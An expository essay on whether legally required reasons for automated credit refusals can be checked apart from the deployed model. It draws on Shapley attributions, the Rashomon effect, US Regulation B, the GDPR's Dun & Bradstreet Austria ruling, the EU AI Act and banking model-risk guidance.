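# Can legally required explanations of automated decisions be evaluated apart from the model that was deployed?

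## One refusal, two accurate models, two sets of reasons

Lenders, insurers and employers use statistical models to decide whom to accept, and laws in the United States and Europe require some of them to explain unfavorable decisions to the people affected. In American consumer credit, the lender sends an adverse action notice, a short statement of the principal reasons for a refusal or for worse terms. Software can derive those reasons from the model used to make the decision. For many tasks, though, the firm could have chosen among numerous models that predict about equally well, and those models can yield different reasons for the same refusal.

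Suppose a loan applicant missed three payments in the past year and opened her first credit account only two years ago. Her bank has built two models, A and B, which predict default about equally well on past customers. Both put her risk of default at 40 per cent. The bank refuses anyone above 25 per cent, so it would refuse her whichever model it used. A standard method of explanation attributes her high predicted risk mostly to the missed payments when applied to Model A, but mostly to the short credit history when applied to Model B. The bank deploys only one of the models and gives her only the reasons derived from that model.

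*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports a similar real case, using records from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Two models trained on those records both classed a defendant as high-risk. The factor with the largest share in the explanation was prior convictions for one model (38 per cent) and age for the other (42 per cent).

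### How a bank arrives at one model

A credit model is trained on records of what the bank knew about past customers when they applied and whether they later defaulted. Training is an automatic search for the formula whose outputs best match those outcomes. The formula gives each new applicant a score, usually an estimated probability of default, and the bank sets a cut-off to decide which applicants to refuse.

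*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo, 2022) works through the process on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten inputs and a cut-off of 0.25. The team trained on 80 per cent of the records, used 10 per cent for validation and kept the last 10 per cent for a final test, because a model usually performs better on the records it was trained on than on new ones.

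Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of such held-out cases that the model classifies correctly. Lenders often prefer AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A model is calibrated if its risk estimates match actual default rates, so that about one in five applicants with a score of 20 per cent go on to default. Halving all of a calibrated model's risk estimates would preserve its ranking, and so its AUC, but not its calibration. All these measures summarise performance over many people, and calculating them doesn't involve the reasons for any decision.

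Developers also choose a model family (papers say "hypothesis class"). Linear models add up weighted inputs, and logistic regression is the usual version for yes-or-no outcomes. Tree ensembles combine many decision trees, each a sequence of simple splits such as "more than two missed payments?". Neural networks pass the inputs through layers of adjustable weights. Within each family, developers choose further settings and often a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order in which the training software reads the records.

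In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) tried 408 configurations from three model families on each of three risk-assessment datasets, using three random seeds per configuration. This produced 1,224 models per dataset, and they treated the best 3 per cent (36 models) as approximately equivalent. A bank with 36 such models would still have to choose one to deploy.

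Some choices made in developing a model have good grounds. Nair and colleagues preferred a neural network constrained so that estimated risk never falls as overdue accounts rise, and it also did slightly better on the final test (an AUC of 0.797, against 0.787 for an unconstrained network). Other choices come from habit or chance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of the field, separates intentional choices from conventional and arbitrary ones, and its standard example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed.

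### From a score to a list of reasons

A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the score. The usual way to compute one for a refused applicant begins with a reference profile, someone whom the bank would accept, and divides the gap between the two scores among the inputs. Suppose the reference here has no missed payments and a ten-year credit history. Two mixed profiles complete the picture:

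| Profile | Score, Model A | Score, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, ten-year history (reference) | 4% | 4% |
| Three missed payments, ten-year history | 26% | 10% |
| No missed payments, two-year history | 8% | 30% |
| Three missed payments, two-year history (applicant) | 40% | 40% |

The method divides 36 percentage points between the missed payments and the short history. Under Model A, adding the missed payments to the reference profile raises the score by 22 points, from 4 to 26. Adding them after the short history raises it by 32 points, from 8 to 40. There is no reason to prefer either order, so the method takes the average, 27. The short history adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes last, which averages to 9. The two shares sum to 36. Under Model B, the same arithmetic gives 8 points to the missed payments and 28 to the short history.

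These averages are Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed the rule for dividing the gains of a cooperative game among its players. With $n$ inputs, the share of input $k$ is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs and $v(S)$ is the model's score for a mixed profile, with the applicant's values for the inputs in $S$ and the reference values for the rest. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $k$. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a certain short list of reasonable requirements. That uniqueness holds for a given model and a given reference profile, and it offers no help in choosing either one.

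The reference profile strongly affects each input's share of the gap between applicant and reference, because an input with the same value for both gets a share of zero. In the Wells Fargo example, one refused applicant had an estimated default probability of 0.294, against 0.016 for the reference. Length of credit history accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap (measured in log-odds, a rescaling of probability) and recent credit inquiries for about 31 per cent. The three inputs about overdue accounts contributed zero because neither profile had any overdue accounts. For a second applicant, with an estimated default probability of 0.858, overdue accounts contributed by far the most, followed by length of credit history.

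Computing the values exactly requires a score for every mixed profile. The number of profiles doubles with each added input, so twenty inputs require about a million scores. SHAP, the most widely used family of methods, includes many shortcuts for estimating the values, and it commonly averages over a population of reference profiles instead of using just one.

LIME, an older alternative, scores many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation. Nair and colleagues consider this explanation unsuitable for credit refusals when the refused applicant and the accepted reference are far apart.

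A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant's file that would have led to acceptance. It bears directly on recourse, meaning the changes a person could make to obtain a different decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) groups counterfactuals with the principal reasons of American credit law as "feature-highlighting explanations", since both pick out a few inputs and leave the rest of the model undescribed. The table shows why the choice of model matters here too. If the applicant had a clean payment record and nothing else changed, her score would fall to 8 per cent under Model A, and the bank would accept her. Under Model B it would fall only to 30 per cent, and the bank would still refuse her after she had cleared her arrears.

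### What "equally accurate" covers

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) named this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. His example was linear regression. An analyst choosing five variables out of thirty has about 140,000 possible combinations, and many of them usually come within 1 per cent of the lowest error. Breiman printed three illustrative equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and he wrote that each equation "tells a different story about which variables are important".

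Later authors turned the effect into a set with a definition. In the version that Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, gives, the Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ L(f,D)\le L^{*}+\epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the model family, $D$ the data, $L$ a measure of error, $L^{*}$ the lowest error that any model in the family achieves on the data, and $\epsilon$ the tolerance. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) instead measure the tolerance from a chosen reference model, which could be the one already in use. This choice can matter to an auditor because a set defined around the deployed model always includes that model, while a set defined around the best model may exclude it if its error is more than $\epsilon$ above $L^{*}$. Ganesh and colleagues widen the definition further to cover models that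 perform similarly on each of several measures, regardless of their family or how their training data was prepared.

The mathematics does not fix the tolerance, which *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) calls "application dependent". The choice can change which models qualify. On a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, Parikh reports AUCs of 0.757 for random forests (a kind of tree ensemble), 0.792 for neural networks and 0.801 for logistic regression, and describes them as comparable. A tolerance of 0.05 admits all three, but 0.01 excludes the random forest. On the same data, boosted trees, another kind of tree ensemble, relied heavily on an external risk rating, while logistic regression relied heavily on how much of their revolving credit people were using. These findings describe reliance over the whole dataset and do not establish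 the reasons for any single refusal.

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still treat particular people differently. If each classifies 850 of 1,000 past applicants correctly, their errors may fall on the same 150 people or on entirely different people, in which case they disagree about 300 applicants. The bank would refuse an applicant with three missed payments and a ten-year history if it used model A, but accept her if it used model B. Brunet and colleagues measured such disagreements using cut-offs that accepted half the applicants. Two approximately equivalent models disagreed about 4.35 to 12.7 per cent of people, depending on the dataset and how the researchers formed the set of models. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) points out that it gives a refused borrower grounds to question the decision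 itself, since an equally accurate model would have approved her.

Requiring two models to make the same decisions is a stricter condition, but their scores can still differ. With a cut-off of 25 per cent, scores of 26 and 60 both lead to refusal. Thackshanaramana's term "prediction equivalence" means only that the models reach the same decisions, whatever their scores.

Two models can give an applicant the same score and still produce different reasons. Models A and B give the same scores to the applicant and to the reference profile. Their attributions differ only because of the two middle rows of the table, which show scores for people who never applied. Brunet and colleagues make the general point that a model's score for a person, the slope of the score around that person and the distance to the nearest change of decision can all vary separately from one model to the next. The same attribution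 method is guaranteed to return the same reasons for two models only if they give the same score to every possible profile.

### Three ways to evaluate an explanation "independently of the model"

Taken literally, evaluating an explanation apart from the deployed model means evaluating it without access to that model. An outsider with only the notice and the applicant's file can confirm that the applicant missed three payments and judge whether the notice is clear, but cannot establish whether the missed payments affected the score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness, also called fidelity, as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The tests it analyses compare the score for a person's actual file with the scores for altered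 versions of that file. An auditor can run such tests without seeing any code or internal weights, but needs a way to submit profiles and read the scores.

On a more modest reading, explanations need only a test separate from the accuracy test. Suppose the bank deployed Model A but mistakenly printed Model B's reasons on its notices. Every score, every decision and the accuracy figure would stay the same, so the accuracy test would not detect that this applicant's notice gave the wrong main reason. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) reach a related conclusion about a harder problem in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. If two accounts of a hidden cause imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is right, so accuracy against recorded outcomes cannot certify either account. They are concerned with claims about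 people, such as an employer's inference that someone lacks diligence because a model forecasts that they will resign early. Diligence stays hidden however many records the employer collects. A deployed model is much easier to examine, because an auditor with access can score as many profiles as she likes.

The phrase can also mean comparison with models that the firm did not choose. An auditor trains or obtains alternative models of similar accuracy, explains the same refusal under each and checks whether the reasons match. The auditor has to keep everything except the model fixed, including the attribution method and the reference profile, and also has to account for chance in the estimation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that SHAP explanations can differ substantially between repeated runs on the same person and trained model. An auditor who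 ignored that noise would count it as disagreement between models. Brunet and colleagues guarded against this by reusing the same samples for every model.

This comparison measures cross-model agreement, which neither guarantees fidelity nor follows from it. Shares of 27 and 9 points correctly describe Model A, and shares of 8 and 28 correctly describe Model B, so two faithful explanations can disagree about the main reason. A program that printed "short credit history" on every notice would produce perfect agreement across all models but misdescribe Model A. Brunet and colleagues observe that disagreement may even result from high fidelity, since an accurate explanation ought to change when the model does.

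If the bank deployed Model A, evaluating its notice means finding out whether missed payments account for most of the applicant's score under that model. It also means finding out whether the other models the bank could equally have defended would have put missed payments first.

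## What the law requires an explanation to describe

American credit law and European data protection law broadly agree that an explanation must describe how the firm reached the particular decision. If a bank deployed Model A, it must give the applicant reasons that hold under Model A, not reasons that hold only under Model B. This follows from the wording of the laws. Whether their purposes require anything more is less certain, and the answer varies by purpose.

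### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to reasons. A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application. If the decision is adverse, the lender must either send its reasons or explain how to request them. Under the Act, a statement of reasons is adequate only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken" (GovInfo).

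Section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to be specific and indicate the principal reasons. A lender cannot simply write that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards. Most of the detail is in *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending. Comment 9(b)(2)-2 requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender refuses someone based on a credit scoring system, comment 9(b)(2)-4 limits the reasons to factors that system scored and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason.

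Suppose the applicant changed jobs last month. If the bank's model has no input for time in a job, the bank may not give the job change as a reason, even though it is true and would worry many lenders. The bank must also disclose a factor that did count against her even if she cannot see its relevance. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". A lawful reason is therefore a fact about the applicant that the bank used in its decision, so evidence about her alone is not enough to show that a reason is lawful.

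Under the commentary on mixed procedures, a lender that scores an application and then has an employee review it must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the lender must give the loan officer's reasons, even if the scoring system looked at the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. The lender therefore cannot substitute one procedure's reasons for the other's, even though it applied both to the same application. It has a much weaker case for taking reasons from a model that it built but never used.

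The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a related statute, also treats different firms' models separately. A lender that relied on a purchased credit score when refusing someone must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them). Disclosing these factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because they explain the purchased score and the lender must still give reasons for its own decision. One refusal can therefore lawfully produce two different lists of reasons from two different models, both accurate. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report. The Act defines key factors by their effect on the particular individual's score and requires them to be listed in order of importance.

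Regulation B's commentary contains no such ordering rule. In the running example, missed payments and a short history both raised the applicant's estimated risk under both models. If the bank listed both reasons in no particular order, its notice would read the same whichever model it had deployed. But a real model might have twenty or more inputs. The regulation sets no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary says that listing more than four is unlikely to help, so the deployed model's ranking determines which inputs the applicant sees. The lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice is therefore much less detailed than a feature attribution, and two models can differ considerably in their attributions and still produce the same notice.

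The regulation also gives lenders some freedom in how they choose the principal reasons. Under Comment 9(b)(2)-5, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Any other method is acceptable if its results are substantially similar to those of either one. The averages serve as reference profiles, and changing the reference can change which factors have the largest shortfalls, so the regulation allows more than one right answer for a single model. This doesn't imply that the answer can come from another model, since both methods start with the applicant's own points in the scoring system the lender used. Points per factor also suit a traditional scorecard better than a tree ensemble, which doesn't assign them. A lender with a tree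 ensemble has to choose an attribution method first, and the commentary offers little guidance on that choice.

Courts have required lenders to give their actual reasons for refusing credit. In September 1980 Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 to buy a BMW, and General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC) refused him, giving the reason "credit references are insufficient". The phrase closely resembled one on the government's model form, and the trial court thought that this protected the lender. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). GMAC's credit supervisor had been concerned that Fischl's credit history was short and that it showed no sustained monthly payments as large as the car would require. The judges compared the stated reason with those concerns and found it misleading, or at best too vague.

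### What the regulator withdrew and what it left in place

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), or circular 2022-03, said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. An endnote came closer to addressing auditing than anything in the regulation. It said that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. Circular 2023-03 dealt with vague wording. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, the CFPB wrote, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of what it implies about income.

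The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The legal effect is limited, because circulars were statements of policy that imposed no requirements of their own, and these two relied mainly on quotations from the statute, the regulation and the commentary, all of which survive. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's express statement that lenders must validate post-hoc explanations. It is hard to see how a lender could know that it was describing the scored factors accurately if it had never checked the method that produced the description. But an examiner must now infer the need for that check from comment 9(b)(2)-2, rather than cite guidance that states it.

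A larger change came in April 2026, when the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test" from section 1002.6(a). The test, also called disparate impact, had been in Regulation B since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. Under the test, a neutral lending practice could be unlawful if it fell disproportionately on a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. That last condition gave lenders a reason to compare the deployed model with its alternatives. The comparison concerned outcomes for groups, not the reasons given to any one applicant, but it was the closest the regulation came to requiring lenders to consider models they had not chosen.

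The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site, reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs are challenging it in federal court, where written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows disparate-impact claims.

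The CFPB did not amend section 1002.9, which contains the duty to give reasons. One of the revised comments still requires a lender that rejects an applicant for failing the entry conditions of a special credit program to notify her under that section. A separate rule of May 1, 2026 removed the reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report about small business loans, according to the CFPB's summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*. Regulators will therefore not be able to use those reports to compare stated reasons across lenders.

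Regulation B's one testing requirement concerns prediction. A scoring system that uses age as a predictive factor must be statistically sound, and the lender must recheck it periodically, for instance by looking at delinquency rates for each band of scores. The commentary requires no equivalent check on the reasons the lender derives from the same system.

### The right to an explanation in European law

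In the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the rules on explanations are part of a person's rights over her data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

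Lawyers argued for years over whether that phrase promised an explanation of an individual decision or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked how the company had reached that rating, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her, including a score, indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court in charge of enforcing her rights saw clear signs that the company's account did not match the facts.

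The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from this duty. It also cannot meet the duty by handing over a formula or a description of every computational step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. As in the American commentary, the word "actually" ties the explanation to the procedure in use.

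The judges also addressed cases where the profiling a firm discloses differs from the profiling it carried out. If the company had merely failed to send CK the profile on which the operator relied, she could demand it under her right of access to personal data. If the actual profiling gave a different result from the "equal weighting" account, the company had to explain the difference and describe how it had reached the actual result. The judges left it to the Vienna court to establish whether the two differed. A bank that deploys Model A but sends out Model B's reasons is therefore explaining the wrong calculation, even if those reasons accurately describe what Model B did with the applicant's real data.

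In its judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such a counterfactual explanation depends on the model as much as a list of principal reasons does. If the loan applicant had had a clean payment record, the bank would have accepted the application under Model A but not under Model B. The judges did not require counterfactuals, and they did not indicate which of the many possible changes to a person's file a firm should report.

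The Vienna court had wanted to go further. Its expert proposed that the company disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and the six months after her own, so that she could check this information. The list would have let her compare people scored by one model, which is a good test of whether the firm described its procedure correctly, but it would have provided no information about other models. The Court of Justice did not adopt the proposal and ruled instead that a firm claiming trade secrecy, or the privacy of other people, must give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court is therefore in a far better position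 than the applicant to compare an explanation with the system behind it.

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right in *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk system of a kind listed in the Act's Annex III significantly affects people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Under the 2024 wording, the firm using the system must explain what part the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision mainly consisted of, which covers more than the model. A bank whose loan officers review every score, for example, would have to explain how the score entered into their decision. The explanation still concerns the system whose output the bank relied on, and the wording does not extend to systems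 it could have used.

It is unclear when this right starts to apply. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* page gives the original date as August 2, 2026. Nine days before that date, the EU published an amending regulation, 2026/1744, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The regulation postponed the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III to December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from most of those obligations, so its own date may not have moved with theirs. A lender would be safer assuming that the right already applies.

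Colorado's legislation on automated decisions extends well beyond credit. As passed in 2024, its AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) required a firm that used a high-risk system in an adverse decision about a loan, a job or housing to state the principal reasons for the decision, including how and to what degree the system contributed and what types of data it processed. The firm therefore had to describe the system it had used. The legislature has since amended the law, and the amended version and its rules are due to take effect in January 2027.

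### Whether the purposes reach further than the words

No requirement for a firm to compare its explanation with those that alternative models would give appears in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's rule on key factors, GDPR Articles 15 and 22 or the 2024 text of Article 86 of the EU AI Act. An argument for such a comparison has to rest on the laws' purposes. In *Fischl*, the Fifth Circuit quoted the Senate report on the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which described the duty to give reasons as a way to discourage discrimination, educate rejected applicants and let them correct mistakes. The Court of Justice of the European Union identified the main purpose of the GDPR's right to an explanation as enabling people to express their view of an automated decision and to contest it.

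The need to correct mistakes gives almost no reason for a comparison. Fischl's credit report wrongly described one of his two current jobs as past employment and recorded an account in good standing with Sears as a mere inquiry. To correct these errors, he needed to know what GMAC had relied on. Similarly, if the bank's record of the loan applicant's missed payments is wrong, she can find the error from Model A's reasons, whereas Model B's might lead her to check the opening date of her first account. For this purpose, she needs only an accurate description of the deployed model, and perhaps a fuller list of the data that went into it.

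Deterring discrimination also depends first on accuracy. The senators reasoned that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less likely to discriminate. That reasoning fails if a lender can use one model and report another model's more presentable reasons. But comparing models could also reveal an alternative that an accurate notice cannot. Suppose that Model B's heavy reliance on length of credit history disadvantages recent immigrants most, while Model A predicts equally well and relies on it less. A bank that deployed Model B could truthfully write "length of credit history" on every notice without revealing that Model A existed.

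The availability of Model A could have decided a case under the effects test. The 2026 rule makes a neutral factor unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or disadvantage people on that basis. A plaintiff might still cite the lender's neglect of Model A as evidence of intention, but the rule does not require the lender to look for alternatives.

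The right to contest a decision gives somewhat more support for a comparison with other models. CK could have disputed the data about her or the way the company had applied its procedure. She could also have disputed the procedure itself, and it would then have helped her to know that an equally accurate model rested on different reasons or would have approved her. Article 22(3) lets a person make that argument. But the Court of Justice derived from the purpose of contesting only a right to understand the procedure the company applied, and it insisted that even this explanation be brief. A duty to train other models and explain the same refusal under each would go far beyond the judgment.

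Education is the purpose that best supports looking at other models. According to the Senate report, refused applicants would "learn where and how their credit status is deficient", rather than only that they had failed one creditor's standards. This wording treats the deficiency as the applicant's own, something she can remedy before applying to another lender. But if the reasons depend on the model, some of what she learns is about the bank. She might spend a year clearing her arrears because of the reasons given under Model A, and then be refused again because the bank has switched to Model B. If alternative models agreed on the reasons, that would be some evidence that what she learned will still apply after the bank changes models. It would be weaker evidence about other lenders, whose models use different data and cut-offs.

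Part of the legislative history weighs against even this argument. According to the CFPB's 2022 circular, Congress also believed that requiring lenders to give reasons would benefit competition among them. An applicant who wants to shop around may gain most from learning what is specific to the lender that refused her. Shortly after GMAC turned Fischl down, a local bank lent him the same $12,000 at a lower interest rate.

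## What compliance audits check now

Only someone with access to the bank's systems can check whether a notice gives the deployed model's reasons. Banks employ people to review their credit models, and regulators review the banks. The standard tests compare a model's scores with what later happened to customers, or compare results between groups, and neither requires anyone to read a notice.

### A credit model goes through validation

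In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on models that large banks had followed since 2011, with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The old and new guidance both divide model validation, the review in which a bank checks that a model is soundly built and performs as expected, into an assessment of conceptual soundness, an analysis of outcomes and continued monitoring.

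Before the bank in the running example deploys Model A, it decides how closely to review it. Under SR 26-2 this depends on the model's purpose and on its exposure, meaning how much business relies on its output. Complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data also add to the risk. A model that decides consumer loans at a large bank would get a thorough review, normally before its first use. The reviewers should know the subject, be independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The agencies call this kind of review "effective challenge".

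To judge conceptual soundness, the reviewers start with the developers' documentation, which should record the model's purpose, the data chosen, the assumptions made and the test results, including results on records from a later period than the training data. The reviewers assess whether the design makes sense and where it may fail. With a traditional scorecard, they can check whether the points for each factor are plausible. A tree ensemble or neural network is harder to assess that way, and for some models the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind them.

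These two options come closest to the subject of explanations, but the agencies offer them as ways to judge the model. A reviewer might compute SHAP values over thousands of past applicants and confirm that missed payments generally raise the estimated risk. That would be good evidence that Model A is sensible, but it would not show that the software that writes the notices uses the same attribution method, reference profile, or even version of the model. The reviewer might also use Model B as the benchmark. She could then derive reasons from both models in an afternoon, but SR 26-2 does not suggest doing so.

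Outcomes analysis compares the model's past scores with the record of who defaulted. If 300 out of 1,000 customers with scores of about 20 per cent defaulted, the model underestimates risk in that range, and the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild it. The agencies let the bank choose the form of the analysis, which can include back-tests on older data or investigations of unusually large errors.

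Lenders usually cannot compare a refused applicant's score with an outcome. The bank turns down everyone with a score above 25 per cent, so it never finds out whether the applicant with a score of 40 would have repaid. Lenders try to fill this gap by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved, sometimes from their records with other lenders. The people missing from the bank's outcome data are largely the people who receive adverse action notices. Even a complete record of defaults could be used to test only their scores, not the reasons on their notices.

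Monitoring repeats these checks as products, customers and markets change. A bank that sees performance slipping may rebuild the model or apply an overlay, which is an adjustment to the model's output. Overlays can make explanations inaccurate. For example, a bank worried about a recession might add five percentage points to the score of anyone with less than three years of credit history. An applicant whom Model A scores at 22 per cent would then score 27 per cent and be refused. Software that derives reasons from Model A alone would understate the effect of her short credit history, even though the extra five points led to the refusal. The monitoring reports could still be in order.

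### The reach and force of the guidance

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. It covers conventional credit models such as tree ensembles, but not generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. A program that estimates Shapley values is arguably a model, and a cautious bank would validate it as one. The table that turns the largest values into phrases such as "length of credit history" probably isn't a model, so a bank could reasonably conclude that its model reviewers don't need to check it. But a mistake in that table could put the wrong reason on thousands of notices.

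SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general. A false reason in a notice mostly harms the applicant, so under the new definition it counts as model risk only if it could cost someone money, for instance through a lawsuit against the bank. That reading may be too literal, since the agencies also list flawed decisions among the harms models can cause. But the new definition gives some support to a bank that wants to keep notices out of validation.

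The guidance is not binding either. The agencies state that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) rules out criticism for non-compliance "alone". That word probably changes little, because a footnote in the Federal Reserve text lets the agencies still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The OCC's general regulations, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, likewise bar examiners from formally criticising a bank merely for not complying with guidance.

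In practice, banks may pay more attention than this suggests. According to a commentary in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule despite its label. The commentary predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and monitor their systems. An examiner who finds false reasons on notices doesn't need SR 26-2, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons.

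The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models, along with an appendix on safety and compliance issues. In the same bulletin, the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

### Examination material for newer systems

In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a separate framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", its new term for AI. Credit decisions are the first use the framework lists. However, a footnote leaves models that are neither generative nor agentic to the principles of the April guidance and describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. If the bank uses a tree ensemble to refuse the applicant, its examiner would therefore turn mainly to the April guidance. If an AI agent gathers her documents and recommends a refusal, the November framework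 becomes more relevant.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary of the framework, explainability is one factor a bank could weigh when classifying the risk of a particular use, along with factors such as the consequences of the decision and whether it can be reversed. The OCC also acknowledges that the complexity and opacity of these systems may make an outcome harder to explain, and that the bank's legal obligations stay the same. An examiner could take this as a reason to look at notices, but rating a system as hard to explain doesn't test the explanations it has produced, and the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

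Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says the OCC's framework does not address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The audits would not secure those explanations unless the auditors also tested them. An auditor who repeated the bank's outcomes analysis would miss a false reason just as the bank's own reviewers had. In an earlier submission to members of Congress, Better Markets (2026) asked regulators to enforce the existing duty to give specific, accurate reasons, which is closer to what is missing. It also wanted SR 26-2 to stop excluding generative and agentic AI.

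State regulators have begun to cover some of the AI systems that the federal guidance excludes. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reports that they have given banks a clearer view of how state examiners may assess AI, including generative systems. Whether this wider coverage improves the checking of reasons depends on what examiners do when they review a credit decision.

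### Audits of hiring tools and technical files in Europe

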